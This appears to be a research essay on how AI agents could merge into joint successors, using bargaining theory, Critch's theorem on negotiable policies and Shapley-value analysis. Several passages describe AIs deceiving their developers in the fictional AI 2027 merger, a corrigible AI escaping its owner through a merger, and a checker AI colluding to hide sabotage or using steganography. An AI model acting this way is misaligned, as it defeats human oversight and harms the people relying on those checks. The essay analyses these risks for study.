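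Ngo accepts arguments like this one for ideal bargainers but thinks they fail when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Each agent has a reason to exaggerate how many resources its goal requires while they negotiate. The agent that later learns it will get nothing has a reason to break the deal. An ally of one agent could also sell the successor cheap supplies on the condition that they be used for that agent's goal, which would divert the other agent's resources.

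Secure joint construction would prevent the broken promises, because the losing agent has already shut down, but it would not prevent lies. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also applies here. When agents have private information, there may be no procedure that reaches the frontier in every case, so the agents can't always switch to a better design.

Honest procedures can still leave both agents worse off than necessary. Suppose the agents must divide 100 daytime hours and 100 night hours. Agent 1 values each daytime hour at 3 and each night hour at 1, and Agent 2 the reverse. If Agent 1 knows nothing about Agent 2's preferences, it can safely split both kinds of hour equally, which gives each agent a value of 200. Each would have got 300 by taking all the hours it prefers. A weighted sum therefore seems best for agents that can verify each other's utilities and foresee most of what will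 happen. For other agents, Ngo's approach looks more realistic, and the Pareto frontier is still useful for measuring how much value a procedure loses.

### Agents without a clear utility function

Both sides of this argument assume that each agent has a utility function to contribute. A neural network agent may have one only in the loose sense that its behaviour looks purposeful, and its goals may be spread through the network in a form nobody can extract.

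Dai replies that the agents wouldn't need to write down their utility functions. They would only have to isolate the parts of their networks that do the evaluating and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of those parts' outputs. They would probably also have to look inside those parts to choose the weights. Dai expects that agents able to separate their goals from everything else could merge, and would therefore outcompete any agents that couldn't separate theirs.

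This is a guess about future designs, and it doesn't help agents that cannot isolate their goals. Those agents might do better to write a treaty and train the successor to follow it. The treaty would only have to describe what the successor should do, so neither agent would need to extract anything from its own network. But both would depend on a reliable way to train an agent to follow a document, including in situations its training never covered.

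### A fictional merger

The best-known published example of a joint successor is fictional. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario with two alternative endings, written as a concrete guess about how superhuman AI might develop. In the ending where nobody slows down, an American AI called Agent-5 and a Chinese rival called DeepCent-2 both secretly pursue goals their developers never intended.

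In the story, the two countries build up new weapons until 2029, when the AIs propose a settlement in which a successor called Consensus-1 will replace them both. Its official purpose is to help both countries flourish. The AIs design it and its hardware together, and America replaces its chips under international monitoring. Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between the two AIs, and it inherits their goals instead of the ones the governments were promised.

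Kokotajlo and colleagues expect that designing an AI bound to the treaty would be easy for anyone who has already solved the problem of aligning superhuman AIs, since an AI that can follow a specification can follow a treaty. They think replacing existing systems with it would be harder, and they suggest doing it gradually. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing hardware, both have replaced 30, and one side then breaks the deal. That side controls only its remaining 70 units and faces the other side's 100 plus its own 30 converted units, which are bound to the treaty. Hiding data centres is also risky, because the cheater's own converted systems would hunt for them.

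The deal is less secure when one side is much stronger. In a response to the scenario, Gatlen calls cooperation between the two AIs implausible because of their imbalance of power and the friction of negotiating. If the stronger side starts with 300 units and both sides convert at the same rate, it can break the deal and still outmatch its opponents until a third of its hardware has been converted. The stronger side could solve this by converting its first 100 units before the weaker side starts. These calculations assume that strength depends only on the amount of hardware, which would be a poor approximation if one AI were also much more capable.

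In a follow-up story, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), three AIs explicitly divide outer space, with one getting 50% and the others 25% each. They also build a Consensus-1, but they go on existing and pursuing their own goals, so it is closer to a shared court than to a merger. Consensus-1 has to run on chips that can run nothing else, which take almost a year to manufacture. In the meantime, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power to stop anyone from gaining an advantage.

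The follow-up takes Consensus-1 from the earlier scenario. Its author was surprised by the similar ending and says he can't tell whether the similarity reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. The two stories are therefore weak evidence that AIs would merge, but they are useful for showing how much verification a merger would require.

### Agents that humans can correct

Many safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. Dai has warned that corrigibility may prevent an AI from merging with another that is not corrigible, or is corrigible in a different way. Suppose A's owner can change A's goals, but nobody can change B's. If A's owner can also change the successor, the owner could set the weight on B's goal to zero once B has handed over everything, so B will refuse to merge. If nobody can change the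 successor, A has used the merger to escape its owner's control.

Dai worries that corrigible AIs would then lose out to AIs that can merge freely. How much they would lose depends on how much better a merger is than an ordinary contract. Where courts and escrow work well, a merger may be only slightly better.

A corrigible agent could also ask its owner for permission to merge. In the follow-up story, the one AI that shares its developers' goals takes the proposed deal to the White House, which accepts it. The commentary on that story counts deference to humans as a handicap, because asking takes time and rules out some actions. But merging without asking would defeat the purpose of making an AI corrigible, so its developers should want it to accept that handicap.

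If both agents have owners, the successor could accept changes only when both owners agree. This protects each owner from the other, but neither could stop a malfunctioning successor alone. Letting either owner shut it down would fix this, but an owner could then threaten a shutdown unless its agent's goal got more weight. The threat would be weaker if a shutdown returned to each owner what its agent had put in. However, the merger would then last only as long as both owners wanted it to. In the cluster example, Agent 1's owner would be tempted to withdraw in the first bad year, when its agent's goal gets 12.5 hours instead of the 50 it could get by bargaining.

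## Merging agents that hold different beliefs

The merging agents described so far had different goals but agreed about the facts. If merging agents also disagree about the facts, they have to decide which beliefs their successor will act on. They could average their beliefs, but Dai gives an example in which this would prevent the merger. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which could otherwise buy 2 units of utility, and each AI values the contents at 3 units. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units. A successor with the average of their beliefs would give each guess a 45% chance, so a try would be worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units, less than the 2 units the dollar could otherwise buy. The successor would try neither guess, and the AIs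 would foresee this and refuse to merge.

The successor could instead judge each guess by the beliefs of the AI whose goal that guess would serve. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that every efficient joint policy uses each party's own beliefs in this way, and that the weights on the parties' goals have to change as the successor learns more.

### Why fixed weights are inefficient

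In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from the whole. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green.

An equal split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Each gives up cake in the case they think unlikely and gets more in the case they think likely, so both prefer this plan.

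A robot that maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights cannot follow it. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, the robot's options are worth:

- 30r if Alice gets the whole cake
- 20 if they split it
- 30(1 − r) if Bob gets the whole cake

None of these values depends on the colour. The robot gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3, gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, and splits the cake if r is in between. When r is exactly 2/3, it could use the colour to break the tie between splitting the cake and giving it all to Alice, but Bob would still never get more than half. So no fixed weights can give both of them an expected utility of 27.

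### Critch's theorem

A policy is a rule for what the successor does after each possible history. The parties choose one before the successor starts, and each judges it by its own beliefs. Critch proves that a policy is efficient exactly when, for some starting weights, the successor's action at every step i maximises

w₁ × P₁(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) × E₁[U₁ | hᵢ, aᵢ] + w₂ × P₂(o₁…oᵢ | a₁…aᵢ₋₁) × E₂[U₂ | hᵢ, aᵢ].

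The symbols have these meanings:

- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. Neither is negative, and they add up to 1.
- o₁…oᵢ are the successor's observations so far, a₁…aᵢ₋₁ are its past actions, and hᵢ is the history that contains both.
- aᵢ is the action it is choosing, which can be a random choice between several.
- P₁ is the probability that party 1's original beliefs give to those observations if the successor takes those actions. P₂ is the same for party 2.
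- U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions.
- E₁ is party 1's expected utility if the successor takes action aᵢ and follows the policy afterwards. It uses party 1's own beliefs, updated on the history. E₂ is the same for party 2.

This is a recursion because the value of an action depends on what the successor will do later. We find the policy by solving the last step first and working backwards.

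At any step, each party's weight is proportional to its starting weight multiplied by the probability it gave to what the successor has observed. If the parties have the same beliefs, these probabilities are always equal and the weights never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, give a short proof that every efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], with each expectation based on that party's own beliefs. The earlier argument about the frontier applies because the successor can pick between policies at random before it starts.

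The same sum is the expected utility of a single imaginary agent that can't see how a coin landed. If it landed heads, which has probability w₁, the world works as party 1 believes and the agent's goal is U₁. If it landed tails, which has probability w₂, the world works as party 2 believes and the agent's goal is U₂. As the agent makes observations, it updates the probabilities of heads and tails by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to the observations.

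Critch acknowledges that the coin is a fiction. It links how the world works to which goal is right, and most people would consider these separate questions.

### How the changing weights amount to a bet

Suppose two parties start with equal weights. Party 1 thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening and party 2 thinks the chance is 30%. If it happens, we multiply the weights by these probabilities to get 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Dividing both by their sum gives new weights of 75% and 25%. If the event doesn't happen, the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the new weights are 12.5% and 87.5%.

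Now suppose the successor divides 100 hours of computing time after it learns whether the event happened, and each party's utility is the square root of its hours. The best division then gives each party hours in proportion to the square of its weight.

| Weights | Hours if the event happens (party 1, party 2) | Hours if it does not | Expected utility by each party's own beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
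| Always equal | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 7.07, 7.07 |
| Changing as the theorem requires | 90, 10 | 2, 98 | 8.68, 7.88 |

The parties have in effect made a bet. Compared with an equal split, party 1 gains 40 hours if the event happens and loses 48 if it doesn't. Both parties expect to gain, but there are only 100 hours either way, so one of them will end up with less than half. Critch explains that an efficient policy leaves no further bet on the successor's observations that would appeal to both sides.

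The betting continues as long as the successor observes things that the parties predicted differently. Each independent event like this one triples party 1's weight relative to party 2's if it happens, and divides it by 7 if it doesn't. If ten such events all happen, party 1's weight becomes about 59,000 times party 2's.

A party loses weight in the successor's decisions only for poor predictions of what the successor observes. If a party is wrong about something the successor never observes, it keeps its weight, but the successor keeps using the false belief when acting on that party's behalf.

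### A test on a frozen lake

The hidden coin also makes efficient policies easier to compute. It turns the problem of serving two parties into a decision problem with a single goal, in which the agent cannot see the coin. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, and computer scientists already have methods for solving it.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, used one of these methods in FrozenLake, a simple simulation in which an agent crosses a grid. Party 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always worked. Party 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, giving each move a 20% chance of taking the agent to the wrong square.

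In the first run, every move worked. The agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the ratio of party 2's weight to party 1's by 0.8, so after eight moves the ratio had fallen to about 17% of its starting value. The agent then turned and went to goal 1. In the second run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. Party 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight immediately fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

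Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party expected at each point, using 100 simulations based on that party's beliefs. In the first run, party 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned, presumably because it expected that a move would soon fail and give it all the weight. In the second run, party 1 lost hope after one move.

The experiment shows that the theorem can be put into practice in a small world where the programmers supply both parties' beliefs and goals. It doesn't test whether real parties would accept such an agent, or whether an agent could learn their beliefs accurately.

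### Agreement based on opposite mistakes

Alice and Bob both like the cake bet, but only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity and argues that it gives an outside observer no reason to favour what the parties agreed on. He doesn't assume anyone is irrational, since sensible people can reach the same preference for contradictory reasons.

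*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of people choosing a voting rule for an amendment. Supporters and opponents each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side, so both groups welcome a two-thirds rule.

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen considering a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both are 85% sure of winning, both prefer the duel. But their true chances of winning cannot add up to 170%, and if they are evenly matched, each has an expected payoff of −2 from fighting.

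Gilboa and colleagues therefore think society should have to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities involved. They prove that, under this condition, society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individuals' utility functions, and its beliefs must be a weighted sum of their beliefs. With equal weights, this rule splits the cake in half, but it also produces the successor that Dai's two AIs refused to build.

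This conflict is hard to avoid. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that a society whose members disagree about the facts cannot respect every unanimous preference unless it adopts one member's preferences. That result assumes that society has one set of beliefs and one utility function, as a standard rational individual does. It does not apply to Critch's successor, because the successor's goal depends on whose beliefs turn out to be accurate.

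Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, offer a less restrictive test. A plan that everyone prefers passes only if some shared belief would make it attractive to all of them. The cake bet fails because Alice would prefer the bet to half a cake only if the chance of red were above 2/3, and Bob only if that chance were below 1/3.

Two AI agents don't need an observer's approval to merge, and each has a good reason, by its own beliefs, to accept the bet. But a government or marketplace operator that writes the rules for mergers could reasonably forbid the bet if it cares equally about both sides, because the bet produces a total utility of 30 instead of 40 whatever the colour of the cake.

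### Sharing information before the merger

The parties could also try to resolve their disagreement before merging. The economist Robert Aumann proved that people who start with the same beliefs cannot disagree once their current beliefs are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said that these conditions are very unrealistic for people, who start with different beliefs and are often unsure whether they mean the same thing by the same words.

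AI agents might come closer to meeting them. Two copies of the same model with access to the same data should have little to bet on, while agents from different developers could still disagree after sharing everything they know.

Agents that already agree can also benefit from sharing information. Suppose two agents each think a claim is 50% likely, and each then sees an independent clue that raises its estimate to 70%. They now agree, but the two clues together would justify about 84%. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes this objection to the rule that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed, since the rule would bind society to a choice that everyone would reject after pooling their information.

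Critch's theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from them. In practice, a party with useful information might prefer to keep it private and win the bets. Critch suggests that the other party could offer some of its weight in exchange for the information, but he leaves the design of such a trade to future work.

The parties may also lie about their beliefs. In the example with 100 hours, party 1 could claim to give the event an 80% chance when it really gives it 90%. This would raise its expected utility from 8.68 to 8.70, because it would lose fewer hours if the event didn't happen. Party 2's expected utility would fall from 7.88 to 7.78.

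### The party that loses the bet

If the event doesn't happen, party 1 gets 2 hours and a utility of 1.41, compared with 7.07 from an equal split. It would then want to take back its resources. If it could, party 2 would gain nothing by winning and would have no reason to risk losing. Critch and Russell therefore think that such bets can make contracts more attractive only if the parties remain willing to uphold the contracts after the bets are settled.

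Secure joint construction would hold the loser to the deal, but a successor that either side's owner can shut down would not.

The agreement works because it binds the loser, but this also makes mistakes permanent. Critch told Filan that he does not see the theorem as a recommendation, and that it shows a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Letting parties bet on their beliefs makes joint ownership more attractive at the start, which could help prevent an arms race between states that would otherwise build competing systems. But it also rewards whoever was better informed. The worst outcome he could foresee was people signing up because the policy looked excellent by their own beliefs, and then losing almost everything.

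A guaranteed minimum would limit the damage without lowering expected utility much. If each party in the example always gets at least 20 hours, the successor divides the time 80 to 20 or 20 to 80. The expected utilities are then 8.50 for party 1 and 7.60 for party 2, which are 2–4% lower than without the guarantee but still well above the 7.07 from an equal split. The guarantee is inefficient given the parties' original beliefs, but it seems worth having if they doubt those beliefs at all.

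### Updateless agents and uncertainty about logic

Dai has suggested that AIs able to merge would use a decision procedure that is "closed under" merging, meaning that merging two agents that use it produces another agent that uses it. He suspects that updateless decision theory, which he proposed, may already have this property, though he says he hasn't spent much time on the question. An updateless agent uses its initial beliefs to choose the best policy covering every possible history, then follows that policy without re-evaluating it after making observations.

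Dai's suggestion fits the mathematics well. Before the successor starts, an efficient policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] with fixed weights. The weights change only if we describe the policy from the point of view of an agent that updates its beliefs over time. An updateless successor could follow the same policy without a rule for adjusting weights. But it would divide the cake and the computing time in the same way, so the suggestion would simplify the successor's design without helping the party that loses the bet.

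*Geometric UDT*, a later proposal, would change the outcome. It treats the hypotheses in an agent's initial beliefs as parties to a bargain and chooses a policy using the Nash bargaining solution. Each hypothesis's fallback is the payoff expected under that hypothesis from an agent that updates in the ordinary way.

Dai made an exception for logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things an agent could work out from what it already knows. Suppose party 1 is 90% sure that a distant digit of pi is even, and party 2 thinks the chance is 30%. Either could settle the question by calculation alone. The agents in Critch's theorem are ideal reasoners who have already done every such calculation, so they could not disagree about the digit.

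Real agents change their beliefs by thinking, and Critch told Filan that ignoring this is a major shortcoming of his framework. The successor could treat the result of a calculation as an observation and change the weights to 75% and 25% if the digit is even. But it is supposed to use each party's own beliefs when it chooses actions. The theorem doesn't specify whether these are the beliefs the party had when it signed or the ones it would have reached after more thought. If the successor can think far longer than either party could, these two sets of beliefs might lead to very different decisions.

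## Who gains and who loses when agents merge

A merger changes how the partners bargain with everyone else. Suppose A, B and C each make nothing alone. A and B can make 90 together, A and C can make 60, B and C can make 30, and all three can make 120. If B and C merge before they bargain with A, the merged agent can make 30 without A and 120 with A. The Shapley value splits the extra 90 equally between the two agents, so the merged agent gets 30 + 45 = 75 and A gets 45. As separate agents, B and C would get 40 and 25, or 65 together, so the merger gains them 10 at A's expense.

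| Agents that merge | Partners' joint share before | Partners' joint share after | Outsider's share before | Outsider's share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 95 | 105 | 25 | 15 |
| A and C | 80 | 90 | 40 | 30 |
| B and C | 65 | 75 | 55 | 45 |

Any two agents that merge gain 10 between them, and the third loses 10, because the total is still 120. If the partners divide their gain equally, each gains 5. Each agent therefore has a reason to merge with another before the other two do.

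Merging can also hurt the agents that merge. Suppose three agents can make 120 together, but no smaller group can make anything. Each agent's Shapley value is then 40, so any two get 80 between them. If two of them merge, the merged agent and the outsider are equally necessary, so each gets 60. The two that merged now share 20 less than before, which goes to the outsider.

### A rule for three agents

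We can use additivity to tell these cases apart quickly. The original example splits into one piece for each pair, worth 90, 60 and 30, and a piece worth −60 for all three together.

Suppose A and B merge. They keep the whole piece worth 90, as they did before. C still gets half of each piece it shares with A or B, so those pieces change nothing either. Only the final piece matters. C takes a third of it when there are three agents and half of it when there are two, so C's share changes by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of that piece. Written out in coalition values, the change is

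[v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)] / 6.

In the original example, this is (120 − 180)/6 = −10. If the agents can make 120 only when all three work together, it is 120/6 = 20. The formula is the same whichever two agents merge, so every pair would gain or lose the same amount by merging. *Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) gives the corresponding condition for merging agents to gain.

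According to Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, merging in larger groups benefits the partners if the other agents reduce the partners' complementarity, which is how much more they add together than separately. Without C, A and B add 90 more together than separately. With C present, they add only 120 − 60 − 30 = 30 more, because C can partly replace either of them. Agents that others can partly replace are competing with each other, and a merger ends that competition. If each agent is indispensable, there is no competition to end, and the partners only lose one of their two vetoes.

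The core also guarantees the outsider, A, less after the merger. Before B and C merge, A can play them off against each other, and every division in the core gives A at least 30. Afterwards, A can no longer make a deal with only one of them, and the core allows A any share from 0 to 90.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

John Harsanyi pointed out in 1977 that agents can weaken their position by bargaining as a group. Chae and Heidhues find in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* that forming a group never benefits its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gains unless everyone agrees, though it can in other situations.

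Agents can lose a lot by merging. Cave proves that if c of n agents merge in a pure bargaining problem with money, their joint share of the gain under Nash's solution falls from c/n to 1/(n − c + 1). If nine of ten agents merge, their share falls from 90% to 50%.

Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, builds on Chae and Heidhues's explanation that forming a group helps the outsiders because each separate agent has its own right to talk, while a group has only one. Vidal-Puga makes this precise in a version of Hart and Mas-Colell's model, where the right to talk is the chance to make a proposal. If a group's chance of proposing is proportional to its size, then in the example where all three agents are necessary, two partners propose two thirds of the time and keep their 80.

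This rule would be risky in a marketplace for AI agents. An agent could claim to be a merger of twenty others and demand twenty chances to propose, and its bargaining partners might have no way to check.

A merger can also benefit the partners by making them more productive. If it raises what they can make by themselves, or what everyone can make together, their share rises by half the increase. If three agents can make 120 only by all working together, two that merge would otherwise lose 20 between them, so the merger would have to raise the total by 40 for them to break even.

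Whether two agents gain from merging can depend on whether the merger lets them share private information, as in an example Vidal-Puga takes from earlier work. Two agents could make 2.5 together if they shared all their information, but only 2 if each has to guard against the other's lies. If they keep their secrets but bargain as one with a third agent, their joint share falls from 2.27 to 2.25. If the merger let them pool their information, they could make 2.5 by themselves, and their joint share would rise to 2.5. Secure joint construction would therefore be worth more to agents with secrets than the bargaining effect alone suggests.

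In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two human players could bargain with a third separately or through a joint venture. Theory predicted that they would bargain separately, because only one of them stood to gain from the joint venture, but they often bargained together. Doing so had no significant effect on the partners' payoffs but lowered the third player's.

### Splitting into several agents

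When agents would lose by merging, a single agent can gain by posing as several. Suppose a project worth 120 needs three inputs, and Agent 1 has one of them while Agent 2 has the other two. Each agent is indispensable, so each gets 60. But if Agent 2 registers under two names, with one input each, there appear to be three indispensable agents. Each name gets 40, so Agent 2 collects 80.

Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues (2005), in *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments*, use this example to prove that no rule can do all of the following:

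- pay out the whole gain
- give equal shares to agents that contribute equally
- leave agents with nothing to gain from false names.

In the proof, the first two conditions require that two names get 60 each and three names get 40 each, so Agent 2 can raise its total from 60 to 80 by adding a second name.

If Agent 2 could divide its inputs among nine names, all of them necessary, it would get 108 of the 120. Agent 1 could respond by dividing its own input. If both used nine names, each would get 60 again, but the bargaining would involve eighteen parties.

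Software agents are easy to copy, but an agent doesn't gain by simply duplicating itself. If Agent 2 appears as two identical copies that can each supply everything the project needs from it, the copies compete with each other. The Shapley value then gives 80 to Agent 1 and 20 to each copy, so Agent 2 gets 40 instead of 60. To gain, Agent 2 has to give each copy sole control of something necessary. For example, it could divide a data set between two copies, delete the original and present the copies as unrelated agents. Yokoo and colleagues assume that every input is unique and leave duplicates to later work.

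One remedy is to calculate a share for each input and pay each agent the total for the inputs it declares. In the example, each input earns 40, so Agent 2 gets 80 however many names it uses. Splitting and merging no longer change what agents receive, but an agent may gain by hiding an input. Suppose one agent owns both right-hand gloves in the earlier glove market. The Shapley value gives 10 of the 60 to each right-hand glove, so their owner gets 20. If the owner hides one, the other becomes indispensable and earns 30.

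Yokoo and colleagues' solution, the anonymity-proof core, removes this incentive too. For every set of inputs that agents might declare, the rule must choose a division among those inputs that is in the core, and no agent may ever gain by declaring less. In the glove market, the left-hand glove gets the whole 60, even if only one right-hand glove is declared. The owner of the two right-hand gloves therefore has no reason to hide one, because that owner gets nothing either way.

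The rule keeps agents honest, but it can divide the gains very unequally. With one glove of each kind, one owner gets everything, although both are equally necessary. In some games the anonymity-proof core is also empty, even though the ordinary core is non-empty for every set of inputs. Yokoo and colleagues give a weaker version that always exists, but under it some groups may gain by leaving. The rule also requires whoever runs the market to know every possible input and the value of every combination.

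Later work reduces some of these drawbacks. *A Compact Representation Scheme for Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Ohta, Iwasaki, Yokoo and colleagues, 2006) develops an anonymity-proof nucleolus, which always exists, is unique and gives equal value to interchangeable inputs.

Yokoo and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of finding a profitable set of false names could deter agents from using them. They prove that, under the Shapley value, determining whether any false names would be profitable is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. This seems weak protection, because an agent needs to find only one profitable split, and the examples above are easy to work out by hand. A marketplace operator should probably verify who owns each agent and treat all of one owner's agents as a single party instead. The agents would lose their anonymity, and owners could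 still try to hide behind front companies.

### When outsiders change what they do

So far, the outsider has only bargained with the merged agent, but in a market it can also change how much it sells. *Losses from Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1980, a working paper published in a journal in 1983 as *Losses From Horizontal Merger*) models firms that sell the same product and each choose the most profitable output given what the others produce.

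In a simple case, production costs nothing and the price is 1 minus the total output. Three separate firms each produce 1/4, so the price is 1/4 and each firm earns 1/16, or 1/8 for two of them together. This is the same market as in the earlier cartel example, but with different units.

If two of the firms merge, they can raise the price by cutting their joint output from 1/2 to 3/8. If the third firm kept producing 1/4, they would earn 9/64, which is more than 1/8. But the third firm responds to the higher price by producing more, and the merged firm then cuts its output further. The two firms end up producing 1/3 each, at a price of 1/3.

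| | Two firms that merge | Third firm | Price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the merger | 1/8 together | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| After the merger | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/3 |

The partners lose 1/72, while the outsider's profit rises by more than three quarters. Salant and colleagues show that when identical firms face this kind of demand, a merger reduces the partners' profit unless it includes at least 80% of the firms. They note that savings on fixed costs could make up for the loss, but here the partners would have to save more than 1/72.

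The partners could also avoid the loss with a binding commitment. If the merged firm committed to keep producing 1/2, the third firm would keep producing 1/4, and the partners would together earn 1/8, as they did before merging. No other commitment would earn them more, so they would neither gain nor lose by merging. The loss is therefore a risk mainly for agents that can merge but can't make credible promises to outsiders.

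Cave gives a more extreme example, in which two agents are better off failing to cooperate. If a third agent leaves them alone, it gets 1 and they play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 2 if both defect and 3 if both cooperate. If the third agent interferes when both cooperate, it gets 2 and they get 0. If it interferes when either defects, it gets 0.

If the two agents stay separate, they both defect, so the third has no reason to interfere and the two get 4 in total. If they merge, the merged agent does best by cooperating, whatever the third agent does. The third agent can predict this, so it interferes, and the merged agent gets 0. Merging solves the partners' prisoner's dilemma but leaves them worse off, because their cooperation gives the third agent a reason to interfere. To avoid this, they would have to commit not to cooperate.

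### Customers, overseers and other outsiders

The merger of the two firms also raises the price customers pay by a third. Customers lose about 0.06 in total, more than the combined gain of 0.035 for the three firms.

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean cooperation between AI agents where people want them to compete, as in markets. They list steganography, hiding messages inside ordinary-looking ones, as another form of the problem. They also warn that groups of agents could collude to develop dangerous capabilities or goals that no single agent has.

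Collusion also threatens safety schemes that set AI systems against one another. Suppose a company uses one AI to check another's code for sabotage. If the two AIs can make a binding agreement, the checker could stay silent about sabotage in exchange for something it wants, and the check would no longer protect the company. Contracts, mediators and readable code make such agreements easier too, so better commitment technology can harm those who rely on these schemes.

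Torges argues that AI developers who want to prevent catastrophic conflict could either build a single system together or build separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid destructive fights. In Torges's view, a joint system seems better for the world, but developers have at least weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

The Shapley value suggests one reason outsiders might also prefer separate systems. Suppose a customer can make 60 by working with either of two interchangeable AI systems. The customer is then like the left-glove owner with two competing suppliers and gets 40. If the two systems merge, the customer gets 30.

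But a conflict between separate systems could hurt the customer far more than a worse price would. If a conflict would leave the customer with nothing, the joint system is better when the chance of conflict is above 25%, since 40 × 0.75 = 30. If the customer would lose 1,000 in a conflict, a chance of about 1% is enough. So Torges's preference for a joint system is reasonable if catastrophic conflict is at all likely, provided that the joint system itself is safe, because outsiders would have no rival system to turn to if it weren't.

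### Whether shared law would protect people

The customer in this example has something to offer, but people may one day have little that advanced AI systems need. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they care mostly about whether the locals obey the law and respect property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they own. Hanson concludes that a good shared law matters more in the long run than giving robots the right values.

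The argument that AIs would leave people's property alone works best if AIs would put themselves at risk by breaking the law. Suppose two equally strong AIs each own 100 units of resources and people own 10. If one AI seizes the 10, it weakens the rules that protect its own 100 from the other AI, so it has a selfish reason to leave people alone.

Dai replies that AIs may not need law to keep the peace among themselves, because they could merge by combining their utility functions. In the example, the merged AI would own 200 and have no rival to fear, so it could take the other 10 without risk. Dai therefore thinks that if AIs can merge, trying to protect people by preserving human legal institutions would probably be futile.

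One critic of the idea that AIs would combine easily objected that bargaining over how to divide the gain is a major obstacle to cooperation between people and would be one for AIs too. Dai answered that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Suppose everyone knows that country A would win a war against country B 90% of the time, and that the war would cost each side $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die that gives A the same 90% chance of winning. But if nobody can enforce the result, A will go to war anyway if it loses the roll, so B's chance of being conquered rises from 90% to 99%, and B has no reason to agree. Agents that can bind themselves to accept the result don't have this problem.

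Other critics think AIs might cooperate less easily than people, because software that can copy itself is hard to punish, and AIs with very different goals and ways of thinking may find each other hard to predict. Cooperation between people has grown gradually over centuries, so it may continue that way instead of jumping to a complete merger.

These objections make a single merged AI less likely, and if several powerful AIs remain, they will still need some law. But Hanson's argument also requires that law to cover people. One supporter of Dai's view pointed out that the European powers fought each other constantly and still divided up much of Africa and Asia fairly peacefully. The rules they followed among themselves did little for the people they colonised. Excluding people from the law is a more serious problem for Hanson's argument than merging is, because AIs could write a law that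 protects only AIs without combining their goals.

The law is most likely to protect people if somebody powerful loses when it is broken, or if the AIs cannot change it. After a merger, there might be no powerful party that loses when the law is broken, but the merging AIs could design their successor to respect people's property in a way it cannot change. They would have little reason to do so unless they cared about people or still needed something from them, such as permission to merge or access to data centres. People should negotiate these protections before a merger, because afterwards they may have nothing to bargain with.

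*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* replies to Hanson differently. It argues that an AI that wanted people to do well would in principle be far better for them than a law-abiding AI that only traded with them. The post compares this difference to that between trading with the world economy and living in one run above all to please you.

In a merger, this would mean giving people's utility some weight in the successor's goal. The other parties might not have to give up much. If people's utility is the square root of their resources, 1% of all resources gives them 10% of the utility they would get from all of them. AIs that cared about people even slightly could therefore do a great deal for them with little loss to their other goals. But AIs that didn't care about people at all would have no reason to give up even the 1%, unless an agreement already bound them to.
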